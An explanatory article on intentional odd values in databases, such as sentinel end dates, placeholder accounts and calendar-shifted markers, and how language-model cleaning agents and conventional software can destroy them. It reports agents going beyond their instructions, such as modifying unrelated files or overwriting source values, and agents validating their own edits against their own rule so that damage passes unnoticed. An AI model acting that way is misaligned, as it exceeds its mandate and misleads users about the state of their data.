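# Sentinel values, placeholder records and edge-case dates altered by data-cleaning agents

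## What intentional odd values are, and why a cleaning agent takes them for errors

Databases and software tests contain many values that look wrong but were put there on purpose by the people who build and maintain them. For example, a contract may end on December 31, 9999, a household may have -1 members, or an account may belong to someone named Test. These values convey information or serve a function, and other programs rely on them staying unchanged. Data cleaning, the work of finding and correcting errors in data, puts them at risk because whoever does it often has little information beyond the values themselves. Language models with access to databases and programming tools now do some of this work.

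An invented customer table shows the main kinds.

| id | name | birth_date | household_size | contract_end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Amina Yusuf | 1984-06-17 | 3 | 9999-12-31 |
| 1042 | Piet Janssen | 1900-01-01 | 2 | 2025-03-31 |
| 1043 | Rosa Delgado | 1996-02-29 | -1 | 9999-12-31 |
| 1044 | Test Account | 1990-01-01 | 1 | 9999-12-31 |
| 1045 | Karl Lindqvist | 1971-11-02 | 4 | 2026-08-31 |

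The company writes 9999-12-31 for contracts that are still running, as Yusuf's and Delgado's are. Nobody recorded Janssen's date of birth, so the sign-up program filled the gap with 1 January 1900. The -1 in Delgado's row means that she did not say how many people live with her. Account 1044 is a test account with no owner. Engineers log in with it every night to check that ordering still works. Delgado's birthday really is 29 February.

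### The terms

In this table 9999-12-31, 1900-01-01 and -1 are *sentinel values*, which look ordinary but which a system's makers have agreed to read as special messages. Row 1044 is a *placeholder record*, a whole row, account or patient that somebody keeps on purpose although it stands for no real person or thing. Delgado's leap-day birthday is neither, but it would become part of a *fixture*, the fixed input data of an automated test, if a programmer copied her row into a test suite. Programmers have good reason to do this because leap days expose faulty date arithmetic.

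*Null* is the database's own marker for "no value". In SQL, the standard query language, comparing anything with null gives "unknown" rather than true or false, even when both sides are null. A query returns only rows where its condition is true, so rows with a null in the tested column drop out of the result without a warning.

A *disguised missing value* is a missing value stored as something that passes for valid data. Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, give it a formal definition. Let *t* be a row, *a* a column, *t.a.v* the value stored where they meet, ⊥ the null marker and dom(*a*) the set of values that the column allows. Let *M* map what is in the database to what it represents in the world, so that *M*(⊥) covers the stand-ins for null, such as "Unknown" or -99. The stored value is then a disguised missing value if

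*t.a.v* = *M*(⊥) ∧ *t.a.v* ∈ dom(*a*).

The value stands for "nothing here", but the column accepts it as data. In the paper's example, an employee had not supplied a tax number when hired, and the row holds 12 345 678 901, which has the right form but is false. An openly missing value satisfies *t.a.v* = ⊥ ∧ *M*(*t.a*) ≠ ⊥, which means the cell is null although a true value exists.

Most of the odd values in the customer table match one of the catalog's 35 types. Janssen's birth date exactly fits the definition of a disguised missing value. The -1 also fits if the column allows any integer, but if the designers limited the column to positive numbers, Bhadauria and colleagues would count it as a domain violation. The test account matches what they call irrelevant data, a row that represents nothing the table should describe (their example is a Microsoft certificate in a table reserved for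 SAP certificates). The end date 9999-12-31 is harder to classify. A running contract has no end date yet, so nothing is missing, and they treat a value that does not exist in the world as a fault of the schema. But their list of causes of disguised missing values includes mandatory columns for which no real value exists when the data is collected.

Delgado's birthday would at most stand out as an outlier. The catalog classifies outliers as "error indicators" that call for judgment, separate from actual errors. In its sample data, one salary of 205,000 is far above the others, which are mostly between 40,000 and 80,000, and the corrected version of that row leaves the salary unchanged.

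The scheme has no class for a value that is odd by agreement. It defines a data error in general as a mismatch between the intended and the actual representation of something real. By that definition, 9999-12-31 is not an error in Yusuf's contract, because it is the intended representation. But the cell does not record what the people who built the system intended.

### Why engineers choose odd values over null

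The most common reason is that a designer has declared a column NOT NULL, which makes the database refuse any row that leaves it empty. A clerk or program with nothing to enter then has to put in something else. The false tax number above arose this way, and Bhadauria and colleagues point out that a NOT NULL rule on a column for middle names would encourage false entries too, since many people have no middle name.

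A date such as 9999-12-31 also makes comparisons simpler than null does. To find the contracts in force on a given day, a query can select those whose end date is after that day. This condition includes contracts that are still running if their end date is 9999-12-31. If it is null, the condition misses them, and every programmer who writes such a query has to remember to add a clause for nulls. Sorting is also more consistent, because a date in the year 9999 comes last in ascending order in every database, while the position of nulls varies. By default, PostgreSQL puts nulls last in ascending order, and MySQL and SQL Server put them first.

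Some file formats have no null value. A plain comma-separated file cannot distinguish an empty text value from a missing one unless its users agree on a marker, and many older file layouts reserve a fixed number of digits for each field, which must be filled with digits. Surveys also need to record why an answer is missing, since a respondent may have refused a question or the question may not have applied. Separate negative codes distinguish these cases, which a single null would merge.

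Sentinels are not always good design. A database that allows null and stores the reason for it in a second column can serve most of the same purposes, though queries become longer. Once other programs rely on the odd value, however, replacing it means changing all of those programs too.

### The semipredicate problem

A sentinel occupies the same field or return value as real data, so it can be mistaken for real data. Programmers call this the semipredicate problem. For example, a function that searches a list must use a single return value to give either the item's position or a sign that the item is absent. In C, such functions often return -1 for "not found", which is safe because positions in a C array start at 0. Python's text search also returns -1, but in Python -1 is a valid position that refers to the last character. A program that uses the result as a position without checking it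 will get the last character of the text, with no error.

The same condition applies to a column. Write Real(*a*) for the set of values that column *a* could truthfully hold. A sentinel *s* is safe only while

*s* ∈ dom(*a*) and *s* ∉ Real(*a*),

that is, while the database accepts the value and no real thing could have it. In a column of household sizes, -1 meets both conditions. In a column of winter temperatures it fails the second. The date 1900-01-01 is safe among people who opened an online account last year and unsafe in a historical register of patients, where somebody may well have been born that day. Safety can also lapse without anyone touching the sentinel, for instance when a company takes over another firm's older records.

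Cleaning agents tend to correct sentinels largely because designers choose values that no real customer could have, and implausibility is also the usual test for an error. Making a sentinel easier to distinguish from real data therefore also makes it look more like a mistake.

A sentinel that can't match any real value can still distort a calculation that treats it as an ordinary number. The average household size in the customer table is 1.8 if a program includes every row, 2.5 if it leaves out the -1, and 3.0 if it leaves out the test account as well. Someone who notices the 1.8 has good reason to want the -1 removed, and well-meant cleaning often starts this way.

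### What a cleaning agent does, step by step

A *data-cleaning agent* is a language model with tools that finds and changes suspected errors in data, either by editing values or by writing code that does. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the wider family of data agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0 (people do everything) to L5 (no human involvement). At L1 the model answers questions and a person carries out the work. At L2 it uses tools inside a process that people designed, at L3 it designs the process under supervision, and at L4 it works without supervision. Each level removes a chance for someone who knows the sentinel convention to stop an edit.

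Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, divide cleaning with language models into standardizing formats, detecting and repairing erroneous values, and imputation, which means filling in missing ones. The two sentinel dates are at risk during error repair, and the -1 is at risk during imputation, because even an agent that correctly reads it as "unknown" may replace it with a plausible 2 or 3. Zhou and colleagues note that older pipelines of hand-written rules are also prone to introducing new errors during correction.

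*TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write a cleaning program instead of editing the table directly. The program then runs on all the rows.

**Profiling the columns.** The system first computes each column's number of distinct and missing values, its frequent and rare values, its numeric range, and whether its entries parse as dates or numbers. The models receive this profile and some examples instead of the full table. In a profile of the customer table, 9999-12-31 would appear as both the latest and the most common contract end date, and -1 as the smallest household size. Either pattern could come from an error or a convention. Frequency helps somewhat to tell them apart, since typing mistakes rarely put the same date in three rows out of five, but it doesn't help with the test account, which occurs only once.

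Next, a model assigns error types to the suspicious values, using the profile and examples of known errors. If someone has documented the intention behind a value and the agent receives that document, the model can take it into account at this step. Otherwise the model relies on general knowledge, which will cover a famous sentinel such as 9999-12-31 better than a code that one company made up.

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for that difference. In the study, agents prepared variables from Next Steps, a long-running British survey of young people. Most of the models consistently got sex, ethnicity and body mass index right, which are defined in much the same way everywhere. No model in any run fully completed housing tenure, which has categories particular to the survey. The agents had the survey's labels, so documentation alone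 was not enough for them to get it right. The models were small enough to run on a good desktop computer, and the largest systems may well do better.

**Proposing a rule.** A second model turns the diagnosis into a plan, for example "household size must be at least 1; otherwise insert the column's median". The rule then applies to rows that neither a person nor a model has inspected. Wang and colleagues attach guards to every rule to prevent *overcorrection*, which means changing an intended or valid value because it looks like an error. A rule can change a value only if the value matches a supported error pattern, does not already have the desired form, and lies within the rule's intended scope. The system also skips repairs that would need knowledge from outside the table. These guards prevent much guesswork, but they protect a sentinel less well if the examples behind the rule treat the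 sentinel's regular pattern as an error.

**Editing the data.** The finished program runs without further calls to a language model, so the system cleaned a tax table of 200,000 rows in under five minutes, for eight cents in model fees. But because the model doesn't read individual rows at this stage, it has no later chance to recognize that an odd value was intentional.

Before the full run, the system compares each candidate program's output with a small sample of rows for which people have supplied the right values. An annotator who knows the convention will leave a sentinel as it is, so a program that alters it will score lower. This check is the best chance to catch the mistake, but only if the sample includes the sentinel. The sample for the tax table had 150 rows. If 20 of the table's 200,000 rows were test accounts, a random sample of that size would include at least one about 1.5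 per cent of the time. The actual sampling is not purely random; it continues until it has covered enough rows, enough erroneous cells and enough of the columns and common error types. None of those conditions requires the sample to include odd but correct values.

On held-out rows from six benchmark tables, virtually every change that Wang and colleagues' system made matched the *reference table*, the version that a benchmark treats as correct. Precision was 1.00 on five tables and 0.99 on the sixth, which is a strong result against careless editing. However, some benchmarks count -1, 9999 and TEST as errors.

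An agent without labelled rows has less to check against. In *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, Fadlallah (2026) notes that a suspicious value may be a real error, a rare but valid signal, or an undocumented convention. If such an agent tests the edited table against its own rule, the table passes. The edit that destroyed the information about Delgado's household also makes the check succeed, because the household now has three members and the rule requires at least one.

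The loss then appears in a *downstream system*, meaning any report, program or test that reads the data after the change. Zhu and colleagues describe how such failures generally progress, from a misread schema to wrong queries, flawed preparation, misleading analysis and finally bad decisions.

### Ignoring, replacing and overwriting

"Handling" a sentinel can mean three quite different acts, and much confusion about cleaning comes from treating them as one.

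An analyst can ignore an odd value in a single calculation without changing the table, for example by leaving a -1 out of an average of household sizes. This can still be a mistake, but the next analyst starts from intact data. For example, a count of current customers that excludes 9999-12-31 as an impossible date would miss every current customer, but the dates would remain in the table.

An analyst can also replace the value in a working copy. Many statistical programs expect null for missing data, so turning -1 into null before fitting a model is good practice, and the original remains available if the replacement is wrong. The risk is that a colleague later finds the copy and mistakes it for the original.

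Overwriting the value at the source is different because it changes what every other reader gets. Whether anyone can reverse it without a backup depends on what the column held before and what the agent wrote. If the agent turns every -1 into null and the column held no nulls, one command restores the -1s. If the column already held nulls with another meaning, nobody can tell the new nulls from the old ones. If the agent inserted the median instead, Delgado's 3 looks the same as Yusuf's.

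An agent told to "clean the customer table" cannot tell from the instruction which of these the user wants, and knowing where an odd value is does not settle it either. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested a version of this problem with genuine errors. For 154 table questions, human reviewers decided whether each affected row could be corrected from the table or should be left out of the calculation. Three models then answered the questions using code. Marking the erroneous cells changed their accuracy little compared with the untouched tables, but supplying tables the reviewers had already repaired raised it by 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points over the marked ones. Even when told where the errors were, the models often failed to work out what to do about them. The decision is harder with a sentinel because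 leaving the value alone is also an option.

### What evidence exists

As of December 2026, no known study has directly measured how often agents alter intentional sentinels, so the available evidence is indirect. A direct test would give an agent a table containing documented sentinels, permission to change the table, and a general instruction to clean it, then count how many sentinels the agent changed or removed.

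The closest evidence comes from Nixon and colleagues, whose survey uses negative codes for missing answers. They ran eight models on 20 data-preparation tasks. The best, Gemma 4 31B, got 86.2 per cent of the variables it produced right, and 94.4 per cent when the comparison left out missing data, which suggests that the coding of missing answers accounted for more than half of its faulty variables. The weakest model to produce valid output, Ministral 3 14B, wrote 1 instead of the missing-value code -1 in a variable for income at age 32. Its script ran without a warning and the column looked normal. In a regression on that column, people who had been in paid work at 19 appeared to have an income £10.60 higher than everyone else's, when the correct result was £38.64 lower. The best model's data reproduced the correct coefficients exactly.

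This shows how much damage one lost code can do. It is weaker evidence about a cleaning agent's judgment, because the agents were writing new datasets from raw files, the second of the acts above. The 1 was also a recoding mistake, and there is no sign that the model took -1 for an error.

Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot odd values when asked. For *SleuthBench*, they planted faults in public tables, including category labels that stand for "missing", and asked six frontier models about them. The models answered 83.8 per cent of the data-quality questions correctly, so failure to notice such values is unlikely to be the main problem with current systems. But each question indicated that there was something to find, and no model had to decide whether to leave what it found in place.

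Evidence on restraint comes mostly from related tasks. *Overacting*, or doing more than the user requested, is common among coding agents. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management cases. They rarely changed the code's public interfaces, the names and parameters that other programs call, with rates below 5 per cent almost everywhere. This may be partly because an interface is a convention written in the code itself, though the experiment did not test that explanation. Closer to data cleaning, *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) compares models' repairs on familiar benchmark tables and on copies filled with fictitious names.

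The remaining evidence comes from people and conventional software, not agents. Both have misread sentinels and placeholder records for decades in payroll, hospital and government systems, and some of those incidents are well documented. They show what goes wrong when the meaning of such a value is no longer known, but how often an agent would cause the same failures can only be inferred from the experiments.

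## End dates of 9999-12-31 that mean "still current"

An ordinary database table holds only the present. When a customer moves house, a program writes the new address over the old one, and nobody can later look up where the customer lived last year. A history table keeps the old row, adds a new one, and gives every row a start and an end. A row is then valid on day *d* if

*valid_from* ≤ *d* and *valid_to* > *d*.

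The current row has no end date yet, so designers give it one that no query will go beyond, often 9999-12-31, the last date a four-digit year allows.

### Hand-built tables and tables the database manages

Companies build data warehouses, separate databases for reporting, from copies of their operational data. Warehouse designers call a table that describes customers, employees or products a dimension. When a value in a dimension changes, a type 1 change overwrites the old value, while a type 2 change adds a row. In a September 2008 column on type 2, Kimball Group (2008) used the example of its founder, Ralph Kimball, moving from Santa Cruz to Boulder Creek on July 18 of that year. His employee record gets a second row with a new key. The first row ends at exactly the moment the second begins, and the second ends at "a fictitious datetime far in the future". Kimball Group also recommends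 a current flag, a separate field that marks the row now in force.

The choice of far date is a local decision. Kimball Group (2008) used 12/31/2199 in sample code from November 2008. The same code ends the old row one day before the new one starts, while SAS's *About Dimension Tables* describes a gap of one second. These gaps are harmless if queries count the end date as part of the period. Under the rule given above, though, the November code would leave a customer with no valid row for one day. An agent that knows only one of these conventions could easily mistake the other for an error.

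Some databases keep the history themselves, in what vendors call temporal tables. Microsoft's *Temporal tables* describes how SQL Server does this. When a program inserts a row, the database records the current time as the row's start and the maximum date as its end. When a program updates the row, the database copies the old version to a second table, sets that copy's end to the current time, and keeps the maximum date as the new version's end. To see the table as it stood on a past date, a user adds an AS OF clause to a query, and the database applies the two comparisons above.

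The products differ in the exact value they write.

| System | End of a current row |
|---|---|
| SQL Server | 9999-12-31 23:59:59.9999999, with fewer decimals if the column stores fewer |
| IBM Db2 | 9999-12-30 00:00:00, with twelve decimals, all zero |
| Teradata, UNTIL_CLOSED | 9999-12-31 23:59:59.999999+00:00 |
| Teradata, UNTIL_CHANGED | 9999-12-31 in date columns; otherwise the last moment of that day, at the column's precision |

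According to Microsoft's *Create a system-versioned temporal table*, anyone who converts an existing SQL Server table to a temporal one must set the end to the maximum for the column's precision, and neither the start nor the end may be null. A column with two decimal places therefore holds 23:59:59.99, and one with seven holds 23:59:59.9999999. Both are correct, although side by side they look like inconsistent formatting.

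Teradata has two names for the "still current" end date because it tracks two kinds of time. UNTIL_CLOSED is used for transaction time, the period during which the database held a row as current. UNTIL_CHANGED is used for valid time, the period during which the information is true in the world. Teradata's *UNTIL_CHANGED and UNTIL_CLOSED* (2022) defines both as covering periods that last forever and periods whose end is unknown. The names make a query easier to read, but the table stores an ordinary date.

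Db2's value, which looks most like a typing error because December has 31 days, is deliberately one day short of the maximum. IBM's *SYSTEM_TIME period* explains that this prevents a time zone conversion from pushing the date into the year 10000. Python's built-in date type has the same maximum, so a Python program that converts SQL Server's end value from UTC to Tokyo time, nine hours ahead, stops with an error.

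An agent that "standardises" Db2's end date of 9999-12-30 to 9999-12-31 introduces an error. If it writes the last moment of the 31st, a time-zone conversion can push the value past the latest valid date. Midnight at the start of the 31st would stay in range under any real time-zone conversion, but the column would then hold two different markers for current rows, and a query for rows ending on 9999-12-30 would miss every row the agent had edited.

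Data-cleaning agents are less likely to alter end dates in temporal tables than in hand-built ones, because the database generates the dates and normally blocks users from writing them. Exported copies lack this protection, as do the many warehouse tables that store 9999-12-31 in an ordinary column.

### Four rows before and after a correction

Suppose a company keeps its customers' addresses in a hand-built history table.

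| id | name | city | valid_from | valid_to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Amina Yusuf | Leeds | 2021-03-01 | 2024-07-01 |
| 1041 | Amina Yusuf | York | 2024-07-01 | 9999-12-31 |
| 1043 | Rosa Delgado | Bristol | 2022-05-15 | 9999-12-31 |
| 1046 | Ines Moreau | Hull | 2023-09-01 | 9999-12-31 |

Yusuf moved in July 2024. The other two have stayed where they were, so three of the four rows are current. Programs can find the current rows with an equality test, *valid_to* = 9999-12-31, or by applying the as-of rule with today's date. On December 5, 2026, a cleaning agent treats the year 9999 as impossible and replaces the end dates that contain it. The table below shows how many rows each query returns for each possible replacement.

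| Query | Unchanged | Null | 2026-12-05 | 2099-12-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *valid_to* equals 9999-12-31 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As of 2026-12-05 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| As of 2024-01-01 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing the end date with null does the most damage. Both queries for current rows return nothing, which somebody will probably notice. The error in the January 2024 query is harder to spot, because the query returns one believable row, Yusuf's old address in Leeds, and nothing for Delgado or Moreau.

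If an agent replaces 9999-12-31 with today's date, queries about past dates still return the right answers, so a test that compares old reports before and after the cleaning would pass. But the table now records that three customers left their addresses on the same day, and a report on departures will count them.

The year 2099 stands for the latest date the agent considers plausible. As-of queries still work, and only programs that test for equality fail. That failure may soon become hard to notice, because the loading program still writes 9999-12-31 for new customers. Once one more person signs up, the equality query returns one row instead of the correct four. An agent might also cap the column at its latest genuine end date, a common treatment for outliers. Here that date is 2024-07-01, so Yusuf's stay in York would end on the day it began.

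A current flag limits the harm if the agent leaves it alone. Queries that use the flag still return three rows, and a simple check can find rows that are flagged as current but have an end date in the past. The flag also identifies the rows to restore.

Some programs move or delete rows based on these dates. Microsoft's *Temporal table usage scenarios* includes a script for converting a hand-built dimension into a temporal table. The script copies every row whose end is earlier than 9999-12-31 23:59:59.99 into a history table, then deletes those rows from the original. If the sentinel had been changed to 2026-12-05 or 2099-12-31, the script would move the current customers into history too and leave the main table empty. The same would happen with the unedited example, because a plain 9999-12-31 means midnight at the start of that day, almost 24 hours before the script's cutoff.

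### Why null makes rows vanish

The "unknown" that comes from comparing anything with null combines with true and false by simple rules. With 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown, they are:

*A* AND *B* = min(*A*, *B*)  
*A* OR *B* = max(*A*, *B*)  
NOT *A* = 1 − *A*.

After the agent changes the end date in Yusuf's York row to null, the database leaves that row out of the as-of query for December 5, 2026. The start date is early enough, so the first comparison gives 1, but the second gives ½. The row's result is the smaller value, ½, and a row needs a result of 1 to be included.

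Negating the condition does not return the row either, because unknown has the value ½ and 1 − ½ is also ½. Of the table's four rows, a query for current addresses returns none and a query for addresses that are *not* current returns only Leeds, so the other three appear in neither result. Searching for rows where *valid_to* = NULL also finds nothing, because SQL has a separate test for nulls, IS NULL.

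A CHECK constraint, which tests each new value against a condition, accepts a row if the condition is true or unknown and rejects it only if the condition is false. A constraint requiring every end date to be later than its start date would therefore accept the agent's nulls. A NOT NULL constraint on the end-date column would reject them.

### When the software moves the sentinel

MariaDB, an open-source database, marks a row in a temporal table as current by setting its end time to the highest value of the TIMESTAMP type. Version 11.5 raised that value from 2038-01-19 03:14:07 to 2106-02-07 06:28:15 UTC. Older tables still held the 2038 value, so their current rows became historical although nobody had edited them.

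According to a report of a bug that MariaDB rated critical and has since fixed, an upgrade left the end dates of current records unchanged, so those records became historical. Restoring the table from a backup that included its history did not help, because the backup contained the old dates too. MariaDB's *System-versioned ROW_END values are never converted from 2038→2106 sentinel on ES replicas* describes the same problem on newly installed servers that had copied tables from an older edition. These servers returned no rows for queries about the present, although the original server had many current rows.

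This is close to the 2099 column of the example. January 2038 is a believable end date, so the stored value didn't look wrong. The software treated a row as current only if its end date matched the value it checked for, so a future date alone was not enough.

### Conversions that lose the date

An agent can also destroy the value without ever evaluating it. Much data cleaning in Python uses pandas, a library for working with tables. For most of its history, pandas stored each moment as a 64-bit integer count of nanoseconds since the start of 1970. The largest such integer, 2⁶³ − 1, covers about 292 years, so the last date that fits is April 11, 2262. The year 9999 is far too late to fit, but Kimball Group's less familiar sentinel year, 2199, does fit and is safer in this respect.

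Software that skips the range check produces a wrong date instead of an error. Davide, in *Wrong output using "to_dataframe" for year above 2099*, reported that 9999-12-31 in BigQuery, Google's cloud database, arrived in a pandas table as March 29, 1816, a few minutes before six in the morning. The arithmetic explains it exactly. Midnight on 9999-12-31 is 253,402,214,400 seconds after the start of 1970. In nanoseconds that number is too large for 64 bits, so the count wraps around, losing 2⁶⁴ each time, until it fits:

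253,402,214,400 × 10⁹ − 14 × 2⁶⁴ = −4,852,202,631,933,722,624.

When 9999-12-31 overflows a signed 64-bit count of nanoseconds since 1970, it wraps around to a date in March 1816. A cleaning agent would then have good grounds to treat the value as an error, since the customer's address appears to have expired before the company existed. Nothing left in the table shows that the cell once meant "still current".

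Other tools have had the same fault. According to Apache Arrow's *Pyarrow allows for unsafe conversions of datetime objects to timestamp nanoseconds*, PyArrow, which moves tables between programs, stored dates beyond the limit incorrectly without warning. Version 2.0.0 fixed this. A user of Debezium, which streams changes from one database to another, found that a date in 3016 became one in 1846. The first full read of the table was correct, so a check on the day of installation would have missed the error, which affected only later inserts, updates and deletions.

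pandas itself usually stopped with an out-of-bounds error, and the advice people give for that error causes a quieter loss. The option errors="coerce" tells pandas to turn any date it cannot handle into NaT, "not a time", its null for dates. A 2024 tutorial, bobbyhadz's *Pandas*, recommends the option. So does Zerve's *OutOfBoundsDatetime*, which names "never expires" as a use of the year 9999 and still lists coercion as the first fix, ahead of a column type that would keep the date. Language models have probably read a good deal of such advice. An agent that follows it gets a script that runs cleanly, and has replaced every current row's end date with null on the way.

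The result then differs slightly from SQL, because a comparison with NaT in an ordinary pandas date column gives false rather than unknown. The as-of filter drops the three current rows, as it would in a database, but the negated filter includes them, so a report of former addresses lists all four.

Recent versions of pandas have removed most of the cause. *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026) announced in January that pandas now reads dates in microseconds by default, which extends the range by a factor of a thousand, so a plain 9999-12-31 loads correctly. Microseconds allow six decimal places, which is enough for Teradata's value, but SQL Server's full value has seven. Under the new rules, text that needs finer precision is read in nanoseconds, which cannot reach the year 9999. But pandas' *Time series / date functionality* also says that single dates that nanoseconds cannot hold will get a coarser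 unit. A program that reads SQL Server's value from text may therefore fail or lose the last digit, and losing the digit is enough to break an equality test against the original database.

Errors at the edges of the date range lasted longer. pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0* (October 2026) lists fixes for calculations that silently wrapped round to an unrelated date. In other calculations, the result equalled the integer that pandas reserves for NaT, so a real date became a missing one. NaT is itself a sentinel, and as with other sentinels, a real value can be mistaken for it. Projects that stay on an older pandas keep the older behaviour.

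Human developers misread the date too, but they can ask what it means, whereas an agent working through a table unattended may have nobody to ask. In the GitHub discussion *error in Time transform of 9999-12-31*, someone offering to fix a failed conversion called 9999 "an odd input year" and asked what the software should do with it. The user replied that another system used the date to mark data that never expires.

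### The case for null

To avoid these problems, many engineers would rather leave the end date empty. A current address has no end date, and null represents that directly, in a form that every database and date library recognises. Null can't overflow, and it keeps absurd numbers out of calculations. If 9999-12-31 is taken literally, the average length of stay in the four-row table is nearly 6,000 years. A single date thousands of years from the others can also distort a database's estimate of how many rows a query will return, which may make the query slower.

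Existing tools support using a null end date for current rows. dbt, a widely used program for building warehouse tables, does this by default, and an example from the database DuckDB combines a null end date with a flag that marks the row as current.

Null has drawbacks too. Every as-of query needs the extra clause "or *valid_to* is null". Some programmers avoid it by having the query replace null with 9999-12-31 before comparing, which moves the sentinel from the table into the code. SQL Server and Db2 don't offer the choice in their temporal tables, since both forbid null in the end-date column. With nulls, the average is still wrong, because the believable figure of 3.3 years is based only on Yusuf's finished stay in Leeds.

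Using null instead of 9999-12-31 does not prevent this problem either, because cleaning agents may impute the missing end date. An agent that fills it in using a typical length of stay does the same harm as one that replaces 9999-12-31 with today's date. Null is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the address is current or that nobody recorded when the customer left. A separate flag for current records resolves the ambiguity if the agent reads it.

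For a new table whose designers control all the queries, null with a flag is a sound choice. Converting an existing table is harder, and dbt can leave one partly converted. Since version 1.9, its users can choose a date such as 9999-12-31 for current rows, which makes joins and range filters easier. To avoid unintended changes to data, dbt applies the setting only to new records and leaves the old nulls in place. The column then holds two markers with the same meaning, and a query for either one finds only some of the current rows. Someone should make the column consistent, and dbt suggests updating the old rows by hand to match the setting. An agent that sees only the table could just as easily turn the new dates into nulls, because the setting is in a project file.

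## A marker date of 1200-01-01 lost in a calendar change

Some designers choose a sentinel date far in the past instead of far in the future. Unlike with 9999-12-31, two programs may use different calendars for days before 15 October 1582 and read the same stored value as two different dates.

Apache Spark is an open-source engine that processes large tables across many computers. *Potential data loss for legacy applications after switch to proleptic Gregorian calendar*, a bug report from the run-up to Spark 3.0, describes two organisations that relied on very early dates. One wrote 1200-01-01 for "unknown date" instead of using null. The other used a commercial library to disguise sensitive dates. The library stored a substitute for each real date and restored the original whenever someone queried the table. The substitute could be any date, such as 0602-04-04.

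Both organisations had problems after an upgrade to another component of their systems. The new version used a different calendar from Spark's, so each program misread early dates in the other's files. Spark 3.0 was about to adopt the new calendar too. The report demonstrates the effect with a search of an old file for rows dated 1200-01-01. Spark 2.4 returned one row, but the same query in Spark 3.0 returned none.

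Ordinary software, not an AI agent, lost the marker, and nobody had edited the file. The developers had good reasons for the new calendar, but they applied it to all early dates before learning that some large users relied on a few of those dates as codes. A cleaning agent that applies one sensible rule to a whole column can make the same mistake.

### Julian, Gregorian, hybrid and proleptic

The Julian calendar has a leap year every four years, which makes its average year slightly too long. The Gregorian calendar, introduced in 1582, leaves out the leap day in century years that are not divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February but 2000 did. The reform also skipped ten dates to remove the error that had built up. In the countries that adopted it at once, Friday 15 October 1582 came after Thursday 4 October.

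Software needs a rule for dates before the Gregorian reform. A hybrid calendar uses Julian rules up to 4 October 1582 and Gregorian rules from 15 October. The proleptic Gregorian calendar applies Gregorian rules to all earlier dates too. According to Databricks, which sells a hosted version of Spark, Spark 2 inherited the hybrid calendar from an old Java date class, while pandas, R and Apache Arrow already used the proleptic calendar. Spark's developers switched to the proleptic calendar partly to conform to the SQL standard, and they warned in the release note that results might change for dates before 15 October 1582.

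### One number, two dates

ORC and Parquet, two file formats for large tables, store a date as the number of days since 1 January 1970, with negative numbers for earlier dates. The program that writes the file uses its own calendar to convert the date to a number, and the program that reads the file uses its own calendar to convert it back.

From 15 October 1582 onwards, both calendars give every date the same number. For earlier dates, the hybrid number equals the proleptic number plus

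*gap* = ⌊*y*/100⌋ − ⌊*y*/400⌋ − 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and *y* is the year, or the previous year if the date falls in January or February. For 1200-01-01, *y* is 1199 and the gap is 11 − 2 − 2 = 7 days. Spark 2.4 therefore stored the marker as −281,230, which in the proleptic calendar is 8 January 1200. A search for 1200-01-01 in Spark 3.0 looks for −281,237, and no row has that number.

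The table shows what happens to several dates if Spark 3.0 reads the numbers without converting them. The figures follow from the day counts listed in a code change by Gekk, in *DateTimeRebaseBenchmark results*.

| Date in Spark 2.4 | Number in the file | Number Spark 3.0 looks for | Date Spark 3.0 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001-01-01 | −719,164 | −719,162 | 0000-12-30 |
| 0602-04-04 | −499,556 | −499,559 | 0602-04-07 |
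| 1001-01-01 | −353,914 | −353,920 | 1001-01-07 |
| 1200-01-01 | −281,230 | −281,237 | 1200-01-08 |
| 1582-01-01 | −141,704 | −141,714 | 1582-01-11 |
| 1900-01-01 | −25,567 | −25,567 | 1900-01-01 |

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of days cannot repair such a column, because the gap between the Julian and Gregorian calendars changes over the centuries and can change within a year. Robbins reported in *Legacy time parser should return Gregorian days rather than Julian days* that one part of Spark turned 1000-01-01 into 1000-01-06, a shift of five days. The same day in 1001 moves by six, because only the Julian calendar has a leap day in the year 1000.

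Apache Spark's *Rebase date/timestamp from/to Julian calendar in parquet*, the developers' description of the repair, gives −719,164 and −719,162 as the day numbers for 1001-01-01, but they belong to 0001-01-01. An example later on the page shows the correct shift for 1001, with 1 January becoming 7 January. (The time of day also changes because of time-zone offsets.) The error did not affect the code, which calculates the conversion from the calendars themselves. But a person or agent who took the correction from the description would move dates in 1001 two days forward instead of six days back.

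In *Date Value '0001-01-01' changes to '0001-12-30'*, Alluri described a date that seemed to jump forward by almost a year when a user inserted it into a Parquet table. The date probably moved back two days, to 30 December of 1 BC, and the software printed the year without the "BC".

### What happens to the marker and the disguised dates

Within the organisation's own data, 1200-01-01 was presumably a safe sentinel. When programs exchange files, a sentinel *s* must also survive the trip:

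*r*(*w*(*s*)) = *s*,

where *w* is the writer's rule for turning a date into a number and *r* is the reader's rule for turning the number back. With a Spark 2.4 writer and a Spark 3.0 reader, 1900-01-01 and 9999-12-31 pass this test and 1200-01-01 fails it.

A query for dates other than 1200-01-01 now returns the affected rows, whereas rows with nulls can drop out of queries. A report would therefore count those people as having a known date, and an average age would include ages of more than 800 years. Documentation gives little protection at this point, because an agent with a list of the organisation's sentinels would not find 1200-01-08 on it and would have good reason to treat the date as an error.

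The disguised dates are harder to check because only some of them go wrong. Those after the reform still decode correctly, while earlier ones reach the library with the wrong day. Repetition can help identify a marker, but a disguised date such as 0602-04-04 occurs perhaps once and looks like a typing error for 2002-04-04. An agent that "corrected" it would destroy what may be the table's only record of the real date.

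### Spark's three modes

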